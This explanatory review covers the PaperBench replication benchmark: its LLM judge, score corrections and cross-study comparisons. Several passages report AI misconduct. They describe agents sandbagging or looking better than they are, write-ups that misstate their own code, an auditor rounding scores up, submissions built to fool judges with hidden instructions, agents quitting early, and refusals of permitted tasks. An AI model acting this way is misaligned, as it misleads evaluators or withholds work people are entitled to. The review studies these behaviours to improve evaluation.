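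A generated rubric may also be better for detecting worse answers than for training a model to give better ones. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had a model edit answers to 105 health questions to satisfy every criterion in a generated rubric, then graded the edited answers with a rubric written by experts. With rubrics from a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, the expert scores did not improve, and with rubrics from the much stronger Claude Opus 5 they improved only slightly. But when the model edited the answers to fail the generated criteria, the expert scores dropped substantially. If the same is true of paper replication, a generated rubric could help testers notice that an agent has become worse, but an agent trained to score well on it might not get better at the parts of a paper that experts consider important.

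## How the automated judge grades, and how far it can be trusted

Starace and colleagues built an automated judge, SimpleJudge, because grading by hand would have been far too slow. Even at the 12 hours per submission they assumed for a cost estimate, one person would have needed nearly four years of full-time work to grade all 646 of their runs, at a cost of about $775,000 at $100 an hour. SimpleJudge costs about $66 per submission, or about $43,000 for all 646. For the main results, it used o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025.

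### How SimpleJudge grades one leaf

SimpleJudge has the model grade each leaf of the rubric separately. One leaf, for example, requires the encoder to sort a simulated robot's rewards into 32 bins.

SimpleJudge first filters the submission. For a requirement about code, it keeps source code, documentation and configuration files, and drops folders of installed software. If the remaining files fit in the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), the model receives all of them. Otherwise, the model first ranks the files by relevance, using the paper, the requirement and a list of file names. SimpleJudge then adds the top ten files to the grading prompt, or fewer if the window is nearly full. In the robot example, a file called `encoder.py` would probably rank near the top.

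The grading prompt also contains the paper, the addenda, `reproduce.sh` and some nearby requirements from the rubric for context. The model has to describe a correct implementation, compare the files with that description, and give a score of 0 or 1 with its reasons. For the robot leaf, it might write that a correct implementation multiplies by 32 and rounds down, find both steps in `encoder.py`, and give a 1. A second model, GPT-4o, extracts the score and a short explanation from the judge's answer and notes whether the score is valid.

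Grading one submission takes about 50 million input tokens (words or pieces of words), because the model has to process the paper and the files again for every leaf. The average rubric has 416 leaves, so each leaf takes about 120,000 tokens.

The model only reads the code, so it can't run the encoder on a reward of 0.4 to check that the answer is bin 12. The filter can also cause mistakes, because the prompt tells the model that it has received every file and should treat anything missing as a failure. But for a large submission, SimpleJudge may have left out everything after the tenth file, so correct code in an oddly named file could fail. For requirements about results, the filter keeps text files such as tables of numbers, so a result saved only as an image would probably fail unless the log also contained the numbers.

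### How often it agrees with people

To check the judge, Starace and colleagues made JudgeEval, a collection of partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. Some replications are new code and others are modified versions of the papers' original code. People graded every leaf by hand, and the team treated these grades as correct.

The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that the human also passed, and recall is the share of the human's passes that the judge also passed. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either figure is low. These are the results from early 2025:

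| Model used as judge | F1 overall | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

OpenAI chose o3-mini because it was almost as accurate as o1 for less than a tenth of the price. o3-mini's accuracy was 83%, so it disagreed with the human grader on about one leaf in six.

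Random verdicts score 0.49, so an F1 of 0.83 is about two-thirds of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. o3-mini's verdicts were least reliable on Code Development leaves, where it got only about halfway. Starace and colleagues call that result acceptable, but these leaves probably carry at least half of the weight in the full test, and they carry all of it in Code-Dev.

Result leaves may be easier to grade because the paper prints the numbers to look for, while a code leaf has no answer key. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) offers some support for this. Stronger and weaker judges gave almost the same grades when they had a complete rubric and an official answer. Without the official answer, grades became unreliable and too high, and again depended on the judge's effort.

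JudgeEval is a small test that covers only five papers, which can't represent every kind of research code. It contains many verdicts, but those on the same submission are often related. Submissions that started from the authors' code may also look quite different from the work of an agent that had only the paper.

The human verdicts may contain errors too, and PaperBench doesn't report how often two people agreed. On *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which tests agents on replicating social and behavioral science, three experienced researchers scored each piece of work from 0 to 3. Their agreement was 0.591, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. People would probably agree more often on PaperBench's leaves, which are narrower and graded only pass or fail.

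### How judge errors change a score

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort scores in a predictable way. Let p be the share of requirements that a submission really meets. The true positive rate, TPR, is the chance that the judge passes a requirement that the submission meets. The false positive rate, FPR, is the chance that it passes one that the submission does not meet. The share that the judge passes, m, is on average:

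m = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

For a Replication Score, p and m are weighted shares, and the formula holds if the judge is equally likely to make mistakes on leaves with high and low weights.

Suppose, with invented rates, that the judge has a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 10%:

| Submission | Really meets | Correct passes | Wrong passes | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 8.5% | 9% | 17.5% |
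| Strong | 80% | 68% | 2% | 70% |

The weak submission scores too high because the judge can mistakenly pass its many unmet requirements, and the strong one scores too low because the judge can mistakenly fail its many met requirements. This shrinks the gap between their scores from 70 points to 52.5. The two kinds of error cancel out when p equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 40% with these rates.

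If testers know both rates, they can recover the true share by solving the formula for p:

p = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the weak submission, (0.175 − 0.10) / 0.75 gives 10%, and for the strong one, (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.75 gives 80%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which statisticians worked out in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Testers have to estimate the two rates from answers that both people and the judge have graded, so the corrected score also needs a margin of error that reflects the size of that sample. In one of the paper's examples, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, and passes 30% of the answers. Testers would need about 200 human-graded answers to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points, even if the judge had graded an unlimited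 number. JudgeEval has more than 200 graded leaves, but leaves from the same submission are related, so they provide less information than the same number of independent answers.

A bigger problem is that the rates differ between agents, as PaperBench's own results show. The measured score can't fall below the FPR as long as the judge is more likely to pass a met requirement than an unmet one. When tested as an agent, o3-mini averaged only 2.6%, so the judge's FPR on those attempts was at most about 2.6%. The rate was probably this low because many of the attempts contained little that anyone could mistake for a correct replication. The judge has more chances to be wrong when a submission is longer and more polished.

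Correcting every agent's score with the same rates can make a comparison worse if the judge's rates differ between agents. Suppose two agents each meet 30% of the requirements. The judge's false positive rate is 10% for the first agent but 20% for the second, whose code looks more convincing. The measured scores are 32.5% and 39.5%. If testers correct both with the first agent's rates, they get 30% and 39.3%, so the false gap grows from 7 points to more than 9.

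*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such differences. When one judge graded answers to biology questions, the difference between its TPR and FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. A difference of 0 would mean that its verdicts contained no information about whether the answers were correct. In the same case study, applying a shared correction to two models produced a confident finding that the more accurate one was worse. PaperBench could address this problem by having people grade a sample of leaves from each agent being compared. That would cost much less than grading everything by hand, though more than relying on the five papers in JudgeEval.

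### Submissions that look better than they are

JudgeEval measures the judge's mistakes on ordinary attempts, not on submissions designed to fool it. PaperBench says future work should test judges on such submissions. It also notes that agents may have reasons to do badly on the benchmark on purpose, as well as to look better than they are.

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that features unrelated to correctness, such as variable names and comments claiming that an expert wrote the program, can influence LLM judges of code.

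Judges can also miss basic faults. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compared two runs of the same test on a trained model. Invalid code rose from 0.42% of the model's answers in the first run to 66.90% in the second, and nearly all of the invalid answers had a misplaced or mismatched closing bracket. But the share of questions with at least one approved answer fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%. This is partly because one approved answer out of 32 is enough, but the judge's mistakes also raised the score a great deal. When the researchers removed approvals of code that could not run, the second run's score with 128 answers per question fell from 96.44% to 66.51%.

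The full version of PaperBench has some protection against this. A program with a mismatched bracket might pass a Code Development leaf, but it would crash in the rerun and fail the leaves about execution and results. Code-Dev has no rerun, so nothing would expose the error if the judge missed it.

A submission can mislead the judge even when the agent isn't trying to cheat. SimpleJudge includes the agent's documentation in the prompt for every type of leaf, and agents often describe their work inaccurately. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by nine AI research agents. According to the study's official judge, the papers failed 52% of the checks for whether they matched their code, but only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values. The rate of mismatches ranged from 0% for the best agent to 84% for the worst, so a judge that relies on the documentation would favor some agents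 much more than others. SimpleJudge's instruction to compare the files with the paper should limit this, but JudgeEval doesn't separately test whether it does.

Strict instructions can't prevent every mistake, because judges can be too lenient or too harsh. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of both. One judge noticed that some of a program's tests avoided repetition but overlooked others that didn't. Another failed a correct answer for not calling a measure necessary, which the rubric didn't require. A stricter judge might avoid the first error but would probably make the second more often.

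### Repeating or replacing the judge

SimpleJudge can give different verdicts on the same submission because the model's output is partly random. This is a fairly small problem if the errors are independent. With a 17% chance of error on each of 400 equally weighted leaves, for example, the score would typically vary by about 2 points between gradings. Averaging the scores from several gradings of each submission could reduce this variation.

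Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the model makes every time. Yang and colleagues argue in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) that researchers who use LLM judges should report an estimate of how much the judges' errors depend on each other. A judge can also be consistent without agreeing with people. Falck and colleagues compared rankings of attempts at their Replica tasks, in which agents recreate figures from papers. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones, two gradings by their judge agreed at 0.66, human experts agreed with each other at 0.30, and the judge agreed with the experts at 0.19. These figures are probably lower than usual because the researchers picked tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed.

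Replacing o3-mini with a newer model could correct some of its repeated mistakes, and the case for doing so is getting stronger because o3-mini now grades agents far more capable than those of early 2025. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini with an older judge on answers to difficult mathematics questions. The choice of judge changed the models' scores and ranking. When the two judges disagreed on questions without flaws, human checks found the older one wrong 96.4% of the time. Disagreements were more common on harder problems. The error rate may be different for PaperBench, because research code has no single correct answer.

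However, scores from a new judge are hard to compare with old ones. On *ReplicatorBench*, the correlation between GPT-4o's and GPT-5's grades was only 0.403. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reproducing machine-learning papers, cites an earlier study in which the choice of judge had an even larger effect. In that study, the share of an AI system's papers considered comparable to human work ranged from 13.64% to 81.82%, depending on which model was the judge.

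This affects PaperBench because Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge, while the original results used o3-mini. The Inspect Evals documentation advises using the same judge for every agent being compared, and *PAPERBENCHX* does this with GPT-5.6 Sol. A shared judge makes the conditions equal, but it can still make more mistakes on one agent's work than on another's.

The best way to change judges would be to test the new one on JudgeEval and then use it to regrade the old submissions. At the 2025 price, regrading three attempts at each of the 20 papers would cost about $4,000, compared with $24,000 to run o1 on them again. Regrading only works if the testers kept the submissions, along with the logs and output files from the rerun.

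### Cheaper judges and more thorough ones

Starace and colleagues tried merging the lower levels of a rubric into broader requirements, which cut the cost of grading tenfold. The same saving across the benchmark would reduce the cost of grading one attempt at every paper from about $1,320 to $130. But they tested this on only one JudgeEval submission, an attempt at the reinforcement learning paper *RICE*, which the judge graded three times at each rubric depth. That is very weak evidence that scores across the whole benchmark would stay close to those from the full rubrics.

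When requirements are merged, the model also has to decide how much each fault matters, whereas the full rubric sets this with weights. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) illustrates the risk. An LLM auditor flagged a planted fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but didn't lower the relevant score as far as its rubric required. In 17 of 23 research packages, it also rounded up the overall score just enough to clear the threshold for acceptance. The paper recommends that models produce only findings, and that a fixed rule turn them into a verdict. PaperBench's full rubric already comes close to this, because the model grades each leaf and arithmetic combines the grades into a score.

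Other developers have given the judge tools to investigate. Falck and colleagues use a coding agent that has ten minutes to explore a submission and can rerun its code. Such a judge could settle the question about the 32 bins by trying a few rewards. Salunkhe and colleagues use an auditor based on Claude Sonnet 5 that treats the agent's report as unverified claims. It traces every reported number to the run that produced it and can write its own scripts to recalculate a result from the saved output, but it can't repeat the experiment. If the auditor finds a serious violation, such as a number copied from the paper, the scoring program gives the whole run a zero.

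More elaborate judges aren't always better. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which covers agents that operate phones, a simple judge matched or beat every specially designed one when they used the same model. Upgrading the model improved the better judges more than refining their prompts did. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, enough to move agents by up to 13 places in the rankings. But checking a research project takes much more investigation than checking a phone task, so tools may be more useful for judging research.

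Salunkhe and colleagues had three people grade 396 runs, one person per run, and measured an F1 of 0.82 between the auditor's verdicts and the human graders'. This *RECLAIM* figure is for whole runs, whereas SimpleJudge's 0.83 on PaperBench is for individual leaves. A wrong verdict on a run changes the entire result for that paper, while a wrong verdict on a leaf changes only a small part of a Replication Score, and an error in the other direction may cancel it out.

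## What agents and people have scored on PaperBench

In April 2025, the best agent in the main PaperBench experiment averaged 21.0%. Starace and colleagues gave six models three attempts at each of the 20 papers, with up to 12 hours per attempt. They also wanted to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic's rate limits kept them from finishing the runs.

The main experiment used a simple scaffold called BasicAgent. A second scaffold, IterativeAgent, doesn't let the agent stop before its time is up. The table gives percentage scores for both scaffolds and for a few people who tried three of the papers.

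| Who attempted the papers | Overall | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, BasicAgent | 2.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, BasicAgent | 3.2 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, BasicAgent | 4.1 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, BasicAgent | 6.0 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
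| o3-mini, IterativeAgent | 8.5 | 16.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 26.0 | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| People, best of three attempts, 3 papers, 48 hours | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

The agents earned nearly all of their credit for writing code. With BasicAgent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.4% on the requirements for code, but only 1.8% on those for running it and 0.7% on those for results. Starace and colleagues concluded that the models could write a lot of code but were bad at fitting the pieces together, testing them and getting them to run. Grading errors may have widened the gap, since the judge was least accurate on code and could have passed some programs that didn't work.

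Of the two best models, o1 scored about three times as high as Claude on execution with BasicAgent, but much lower on code. Claude came first overall because code carries so much of the weight.

The 2025 agents mostly earned their scores by replicating a small part of every paper rather than a few papers perfectly. With IterativeAgent, o1's average score on a single paper ranged from 9.8%, on a study of why fine-tuned reinforcement learning models forget what they learned, to 46.6%, on *Sequential Neural Score Estimation*, which presents a statistical method for fitting simulations to data. o3-mini, one of the weakest models, got the highest score of any single 12-hour attempt, 68.0%, on the same paper. Its other two attempts at that paper scored 54.2% and 14.4%.

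### How the scaffold changed the ranking

BasicAgent includes a tool for the agent to call when it has finished. Most models called it early, usually claiming that their instructions asked for only a partial replication. IterativeAgent removes this tool and prompts the model at every turn to take only the next step toward replicating the paper. If the model replies without using a tool, the scaffold sends it another message and continues.

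The change nearly doubled o1's score and more than tripled o3-mini's, but it lowered Claude's by about five points, so o1 moved ahead of Claude. Starace and colleagues think the new prompts happened to suit OpenAI's reasoning models. They suspect Claude could have beaten o1's 24.4% if they had kept the BasicAgent prompts and only stopped Claude from finishing early. They didn't test this, so the results don't show which model is better at the task.

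Keeping o1 at work for 12 hours produced more code but no more working experiments. Its score on code leaves rose from 19.5% to 43.3%, while its score on execution leaves slipped from 5.7% to 4.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. With a 36-hour limit, its code score stayed about the same, while execution rose to 7.4% and results to 1.4%. Its overall score rose by only 1.6 points.

On Code-Dev, o1 scored 43.4%, almost exactly its score on the code requirements in the full test, so removing the experiments doesn't seem to have helped it write better code.

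### How people compared with o1

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, at universities including Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. Candidates had to pass a technical test. The researchers chose four papers and collected three independent attempts at each, assigning people based on which papers participants felt most confident about.

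The participants received the same materials as the agents and nearly the same instructions. Most attempts used the same type of GPU, but four used a faster one because of a shortage. The blacklisted websites were off limits to participants too. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the 41.4% is a score for experts with the AI tools of the time.

They worked part-time for up to four weeks and recorded their hours, including time when their experiments ran unattended. After one week, the researchers graded all the attempts and let only the best one for each paper continue. They also graded copies of the work saved at different times, and did the same for a 36-hour run of o1.

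At first, o1 was ahead. It wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but its score barely rose after that. People started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, and overtook o1 after about 24 hours of work. One of the four human attempts ended at 24 hours, so the final comparison covers three papers. On those, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

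The comparison favors the people, because their score uses the best of three attempts at each paper, whereas the scores plotted for o1 are averages of three runs. For the 12-hour runs, using o1's best attempt at each of the 20 papers instead of the average would raise its score from 24.4% to 29.8%. An advantage of that size would account for about a third of the people's 14.8-point lead.

A bigger weakness is that the human score comes from only three attempts, one per paper. One person who picked the wrong approach, or knew the subject unusually well, could have moved the average by several points. o1 scored about the same on these three papers as on all 20, so they were at least not unusually hard or easy for it.

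The best human attempts scored only 8.9% on results, even though they came from experts working on papers they had felt confident about. A low score on results therefore doesn't necessarily show that an agent failed to understand the paper. Forty-eight hours may be too short, since Starace and colleagues estimate that a complete replication takes an expert at least several days of work. They don't expect even the original authors' code to earn a perfect score, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs, so most submissions may be unable to earn one either.

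### Scores since 2025

OpenAI continued to use PaperBench for its own models, but with fewer papers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025) covers GPT-5.2-Codex, a model specialized for programming. OpenAI tested it without web browsing on the ten papers that need less than 10 gigabytes of outside data. GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models, though the card shows the scores only in a chart. OpenAI still concluded that the model fell short of its High threshold for AI self-improvement, defined as matching a capable mid-career research engineer.

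Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) listed three tests of self-improvement. PaperBench was no longer among them, and the card's section on self-improvement doesn't explain why. Two of the three tests use code and research problems from inside the company, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training, but outsiders can't repeat the tests.

Most of the high scores from other developers are for Code-Dev. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot on its model of the same name, gives 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, 63.7% for GPT-5.2 and 72.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. In August 2026, Qwen published a score of 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, up from 64.8% for its predecessor, Qwen3.7-Max. Qwen labels the row in its results table only "PaperBench" and specifies Code-Dev in a note below the table.

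The next table lists the conditions behind the main scores.

| Who attempted the papers | Score | Variant | Papers | Scaffold | Time limit | Judge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | Full | 20 | BasicAgent | 12 hours | o3-mini | Starace and colleagues |
| o1 | 24.4% | Full | 20 | IterativeAgent | 12 hours | o3-mini | Starace and colleagues |
| People, best of three | 41.4% | Full | 3 | None | 48 hours | o3-mini | Starace and colleagues |
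| GPT-5.5 | 29.45% | Full | 20 | Codex | 24 hours | GPT-5.4 | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | In a chart | Subset | 10 | Not named | Not given | Not named | OpenAI |
| o1 | 43.4% | Code-Dev | 20 | IterativeAgent | Not given | o3-mini | Starace and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.5% | Code-Dev | Not given | Not named | Not given | Not named | *Kimi K2.5* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.9% | Code-Dev | Not given | Not named | Not given | Not named | *Kimi K2.5* |
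| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7% | Code-Dev | 20 | ReproAgent | Five rounds of repairs | Code-Dev procedure | *ReproAgent* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% | Code-Dev | Not given | BasicAgent | 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% | Code-Dev | Not given | BasicAgent | 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | Code-Dev | Not given | BasicAgent | 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen |
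| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% | Code-Dev | Not given | BasicAgent | 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen |

### Which scores can be compared

Scores from the same source are the safest to compare. The 2025 agents that used the same scaffold had the same papers, time limit and judge. Qwen describes a single setup for its whole row of scores, so those are also reasonably comparable. However, it warns that the results for Claude Fable 5 "may involve fallbacks", presumably meaning that another model handled some of the requests. In *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 itself under the same conditions as its own model, but the 47.1% it lists for DeepSeek-V3.2 is an existing published score that may come from a different setup.

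Comparing scores from different sources is much riskier, even when they are for the same variant. GPT-5.5 scored 29.45% on the full test, while Qwen reports 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Code-Dev, and the difference in variants can't fully explain that gap. Code makes up roughly half the weight in the full test, so GPT-5.5 met at most about 60% of the code requirements, even if all its points came from code. The newer model may be better, but a jump of 30 points or more between neighboring versions is hard to believe. More likely, GPT-5.4 is a stricter judge than Claude Opus 4.6, or GPT-5.5 did worse with the Codex scaffold than it would have with BasicAgent.

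It is hard to tell how much agents have improved on the full test, because different judges graded the older and newer runs. Scores rose from o1's 24.4% to GPT-5.5's 29.45%, which looks small for more than a year of progress. If the newer judge is stricter, agents have improved more than these scores suggest.

Progress is clearer on code, where Code-Dev scores have risen from 43.4% to above 90%. A change of judge is unlikely to explain all of that increase. The best agents now score well above the 72.4% that human experts got for code in 2025, although the experts attempted only three papers and a different judge graded their work. There is no similar evidence that agents have overtaken people on execution or results. GPT-5.5's overall score was below the human one, but OpenAI has released newer models since.

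Some published comparisons mix the two variants. *ReproAgent* describes a scaffold that extracts a list of requirements from the paper, collects relevant code from related projects and checks each new file against both. For a paper on pruning language models, one of its tables lists 16.6% for BasicAgent, 22.4% for IterativeAgent and 67.8% for ReproAgent. The first two scores exactly match the averages that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got for that paper on the full test in 2025, while the third is a Code-Dev score for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. The BasicAgent and IterativeAgent scores for the next paper in the table also match Claude 3.5 Sonnet's full-test averages. Most of the apparent 51-point gain over BasicAgent could therefore come from the easier variant and the better model instead of the scaffold.

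### Whether models remember the papers

Models from 2026 have had much more opportunity than those from early 2025 to learn the authors' public code during training. They could also have learned the rubrics, which OpenAI released with the benchmark.

Remembering the authors' code would probably help an agent most on Code-Dev, where it could earn credit just by writing down what it remembered. On the full test, the agent would still have to fill in whatever the code leaves out, since it often doesn't cover the whole paper. It would also have to write the required `reproduce.sh` script, which the authors' code doesn't include, and get the experiments to run.

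Qwen3.8-Max came first on PaperBench but on none of the other 11 coding tests in Qwen's results. This is a weak reason to suspect that it saw more PaperBench material in training than its rivals did. It could also have come first by chance, since its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is only 2.5 points, or because it is especially good at this kind of work. It also improved greatly on its predecessor in several other coding tests, so its jump on PaperBench isn't unusual.

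Turning off web browsing, as OpenAI did for its ten-paper subset, stops an agent from looking up the code but not from remembering it. A better solution is to use papers that are newer than the model. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), a different test of rebuilding experiments, started from an older benchmark of 13 papers. Because models might remember papers that old, it built a new test set of 40 papers released after 2025. But such a set goes out of date as soon as developers train the next generation of models. For PaperBench, each update would also need new rubrics, which take weeks per paper to write.

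### How much scores vary, and what it costs to find out

The same agent can score very differently on repeated attempts at the same paper. o1 with IterativeAgent scored 21.4%, 0% and 28.9% on the paper about neural networks that solve physics equations. Gemini 2.0 Flash with BasicAgent scored 0% twice and then 32.3% on a paper about statistical approximation. Because of this variation, Starace and colleagues recommend running each agent several times.

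Averaging over 20 papers removes much of this variation, but not all of it. If each of o1's three rounds of attempts with IterativeAgent counts as a separate test of all 20 papers, the averages are 26.3%, 24.4% and 22.5%. From such a small sample, the standard deviation between rounds is about 1.9 points. Two equally good agents that each made one round of attempts would then typically differ by about 2.7 points, because the variation in both scores contributes to the difference:

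√(1.9² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.7

This makes some reported leads meaningless. *ReproAgent* ran each paper once per setup, and its 73.7% on Code-Dev is only 0.2 points above the score of DeepCode, the best earlier system it lists. Its lead over PaperCoder, which scored 45.1%, is far too large for this kind of variation to explain, though the systems may have used different models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, with a published margin of error of 0.8 points. That margin reflects only the differences between rounds on the same 20 papers, so it doesn't measure how well the score would carry over to other papers. If the 20 papers are treated as a sample from a larger group of similar ones, the differences between Claude's scores on individual papers give a standard error of about 2 points, which only testing more papers would reduce. The individual scores average 19.8%, not 21.0%, and the PaperBench paper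 doesn't explain the difference.

Researchers don't run more tests mainly because of the cost. In 2025, three attempts by o1 at every paper cost about $28,000, including grading but not the GPUs. Starace and colleagues note that shorter runs could save money, because o1 gained so little after the first hour. But shorter runs make sense only for agents that stop improving early. An agent that keeps making progress, as the people did, would lose the time in which it earns credit for running experiments and matching results.

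## Replication tests built after PaperBench

PaperBench covers only machine learning, gives much of its credit for code that looks right, needs weeks of expert work per paper, and tests only whether agents can match published results. Several tests released in 2026 differ from it in one or more of these ways.

### Other sciences and regenerated evidence

The company UniPat AI released *PAPERBENCHX* in October 2026. The test has 93 tasks from 93 papers in 12 research areas, but 70 of the tasks concern antennas, radio filters or devices that control light. The rest come from computational chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics.

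Agents have to use each field's simulation software. In one task, the agent uses Meep, a free program for simulating light, to find the wavelengths at which a grating resonates. The grating is a stack of thin layers with slots cut through it. The agent has to simulate the stack without slots and with slots of four widths, and keep the raw spectra, the logs, and records showing that the answer holds up in a finer simulation. If it can't identify a resonance, it must report that rather than fill in the paper's value. It has seven hours, the median time limit for the benchmark.

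Each task covers one key experiment, and the instructions list the conditions to simulate and the evidence to deliver. PaperBench agents have to work out much of this from the paper. The rubrics are also shorter than PaperBench's, with 3,168 items in total and a median of 38 per task. Building and checking a task took about ten hours of expert work.

As part of that work, an expert had to complete the experiment in the same software environment and then rerun the solution from a clean copy, so a low score can't mean that the task was impossible. A low score on PaperBench could mean that, because Starace and colleagues don't expect even the original authors' code to earn full marks.

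The largest change is in what counts as evidence. As in PaperBench, the testers run the agent's `reproduce.sh` script again in a fresh environment. But they first delete its output files and cut off network access, and the grader considers only what this run produces. If the agent says a simulation settled on a stable answer, the run must produce a record of that. If it reports a measurement, the run must produce the raw output and the analysis behind it. Programs check units and numerical tolerances, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges whatever requires scientific interpretation.

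PaperBench's judge grades many requirements by reading only the source code. In *PAPERBENCHX*, even the requirements about the scientific model depend on the rerun. One requirement for the grating is that the structure the program actually simulated had the right six layers, so a plausible script that crashes at the start would get no credit for it.

The grading can still be wrong even when the work is rerun. UniPat AI tested its graders on deliberately corrupted submissions, including some with hidden instructions to the judge. This is useful, but narrower than checking whether the judge agrees with people on ordinary submissions. GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the ten models tested, so it grades its own work. Outsiders can inspect only 12 of the tasks, because the company keeps the other 81 private so that developers can't train on them.

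### Partial credit and full replication

*PAPERBENCHX* reports a partial score and a full-replication rate as the main results for each agent. The partial score is the agent's average rubric score, like the average Replication Score in PaperBench. The full-replication rate is the share of tasks on which the agent scored above 90%. The rubrics divide requirements into modeling (setting up the right scientific model), execution (running it properly) and validation (showing that the results support the paper's claim). The table gives percentages for six of the ten agents, and the average for all ten.

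| Agent | Partial score | Full replication | Modeling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.08 | 13.98 | 72.72 | 69.35 | 52.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.17 | 12.90 | 71.00 | 69.92 | 51.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.07 | 9.68 | 69.85 | 71.23 | 45.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.52 | 7.53 | 66.99 | 67.16 | 47.76 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.24 | 7.53 | 62.40 | 60.70 | 42.32 |
| HY3 | 27.53 | 2.15 | 36.83 | 40.59 | 19.67 |
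| Average of all ten | 49.26 | 8.60 | 62.73 | 61.83 | 42.91 |

Claude Fable 5.1 refused about 12% of the tasks. Its scores on those come from Claude Opus 5, which took over automatically.

GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available credit but fully replicated only 13 of the 93 experiments. An average can't reveal this, as two invented agents with ten tasks each show:

| Agent | Scores on the ten tasks | Partial score | Full replication |
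|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% on one task, 55% on nine | 59% | 10% |
| B | 95% on six tasks, 5% on four | 59% | 60% |

GPT-6 Astra, which usually got about halfway, is much more like agent A. Its 13 full replications each scored between 90% and 100%, so it must have averaged between 52% and 54% on the other 80 tasks.

The weight of validation makes the last part of the score especially hard to earn. The averages in the first table imply that validation carries roughly two-thirds of the total weight. If it carries exactly two-thirds, the score R is

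R = 1/3 × a + 2/3 × v

where a is the combined score for modeling and execution, and v is the score for validation. An agent with a perfect a still needs v above 85% to pass the 90% mark. If a is 80%, v must be above 95%. The ten agents made 930 attempts in total, and 304 of them scored at least 80% on both modeling and execution. The average validation score for those 304 was only 58%, and just 53 of them counted as full replications.

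The 90% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A submission that scores exactly 90% fails, while one that scores 91% passes even if the missing 9% includes something important. But near misses don't fully explain the low rate of full replication, since for 71 of the tasks no agent produced a full replication, and GPT-6 Astra's typical incomplete attempt scored far below the threshold. Partial scores are better for tracking progress because they can rise long before an agent completes any task. The full replication rate is much more informative for deciding whether to give an agent a replication job without supervision.

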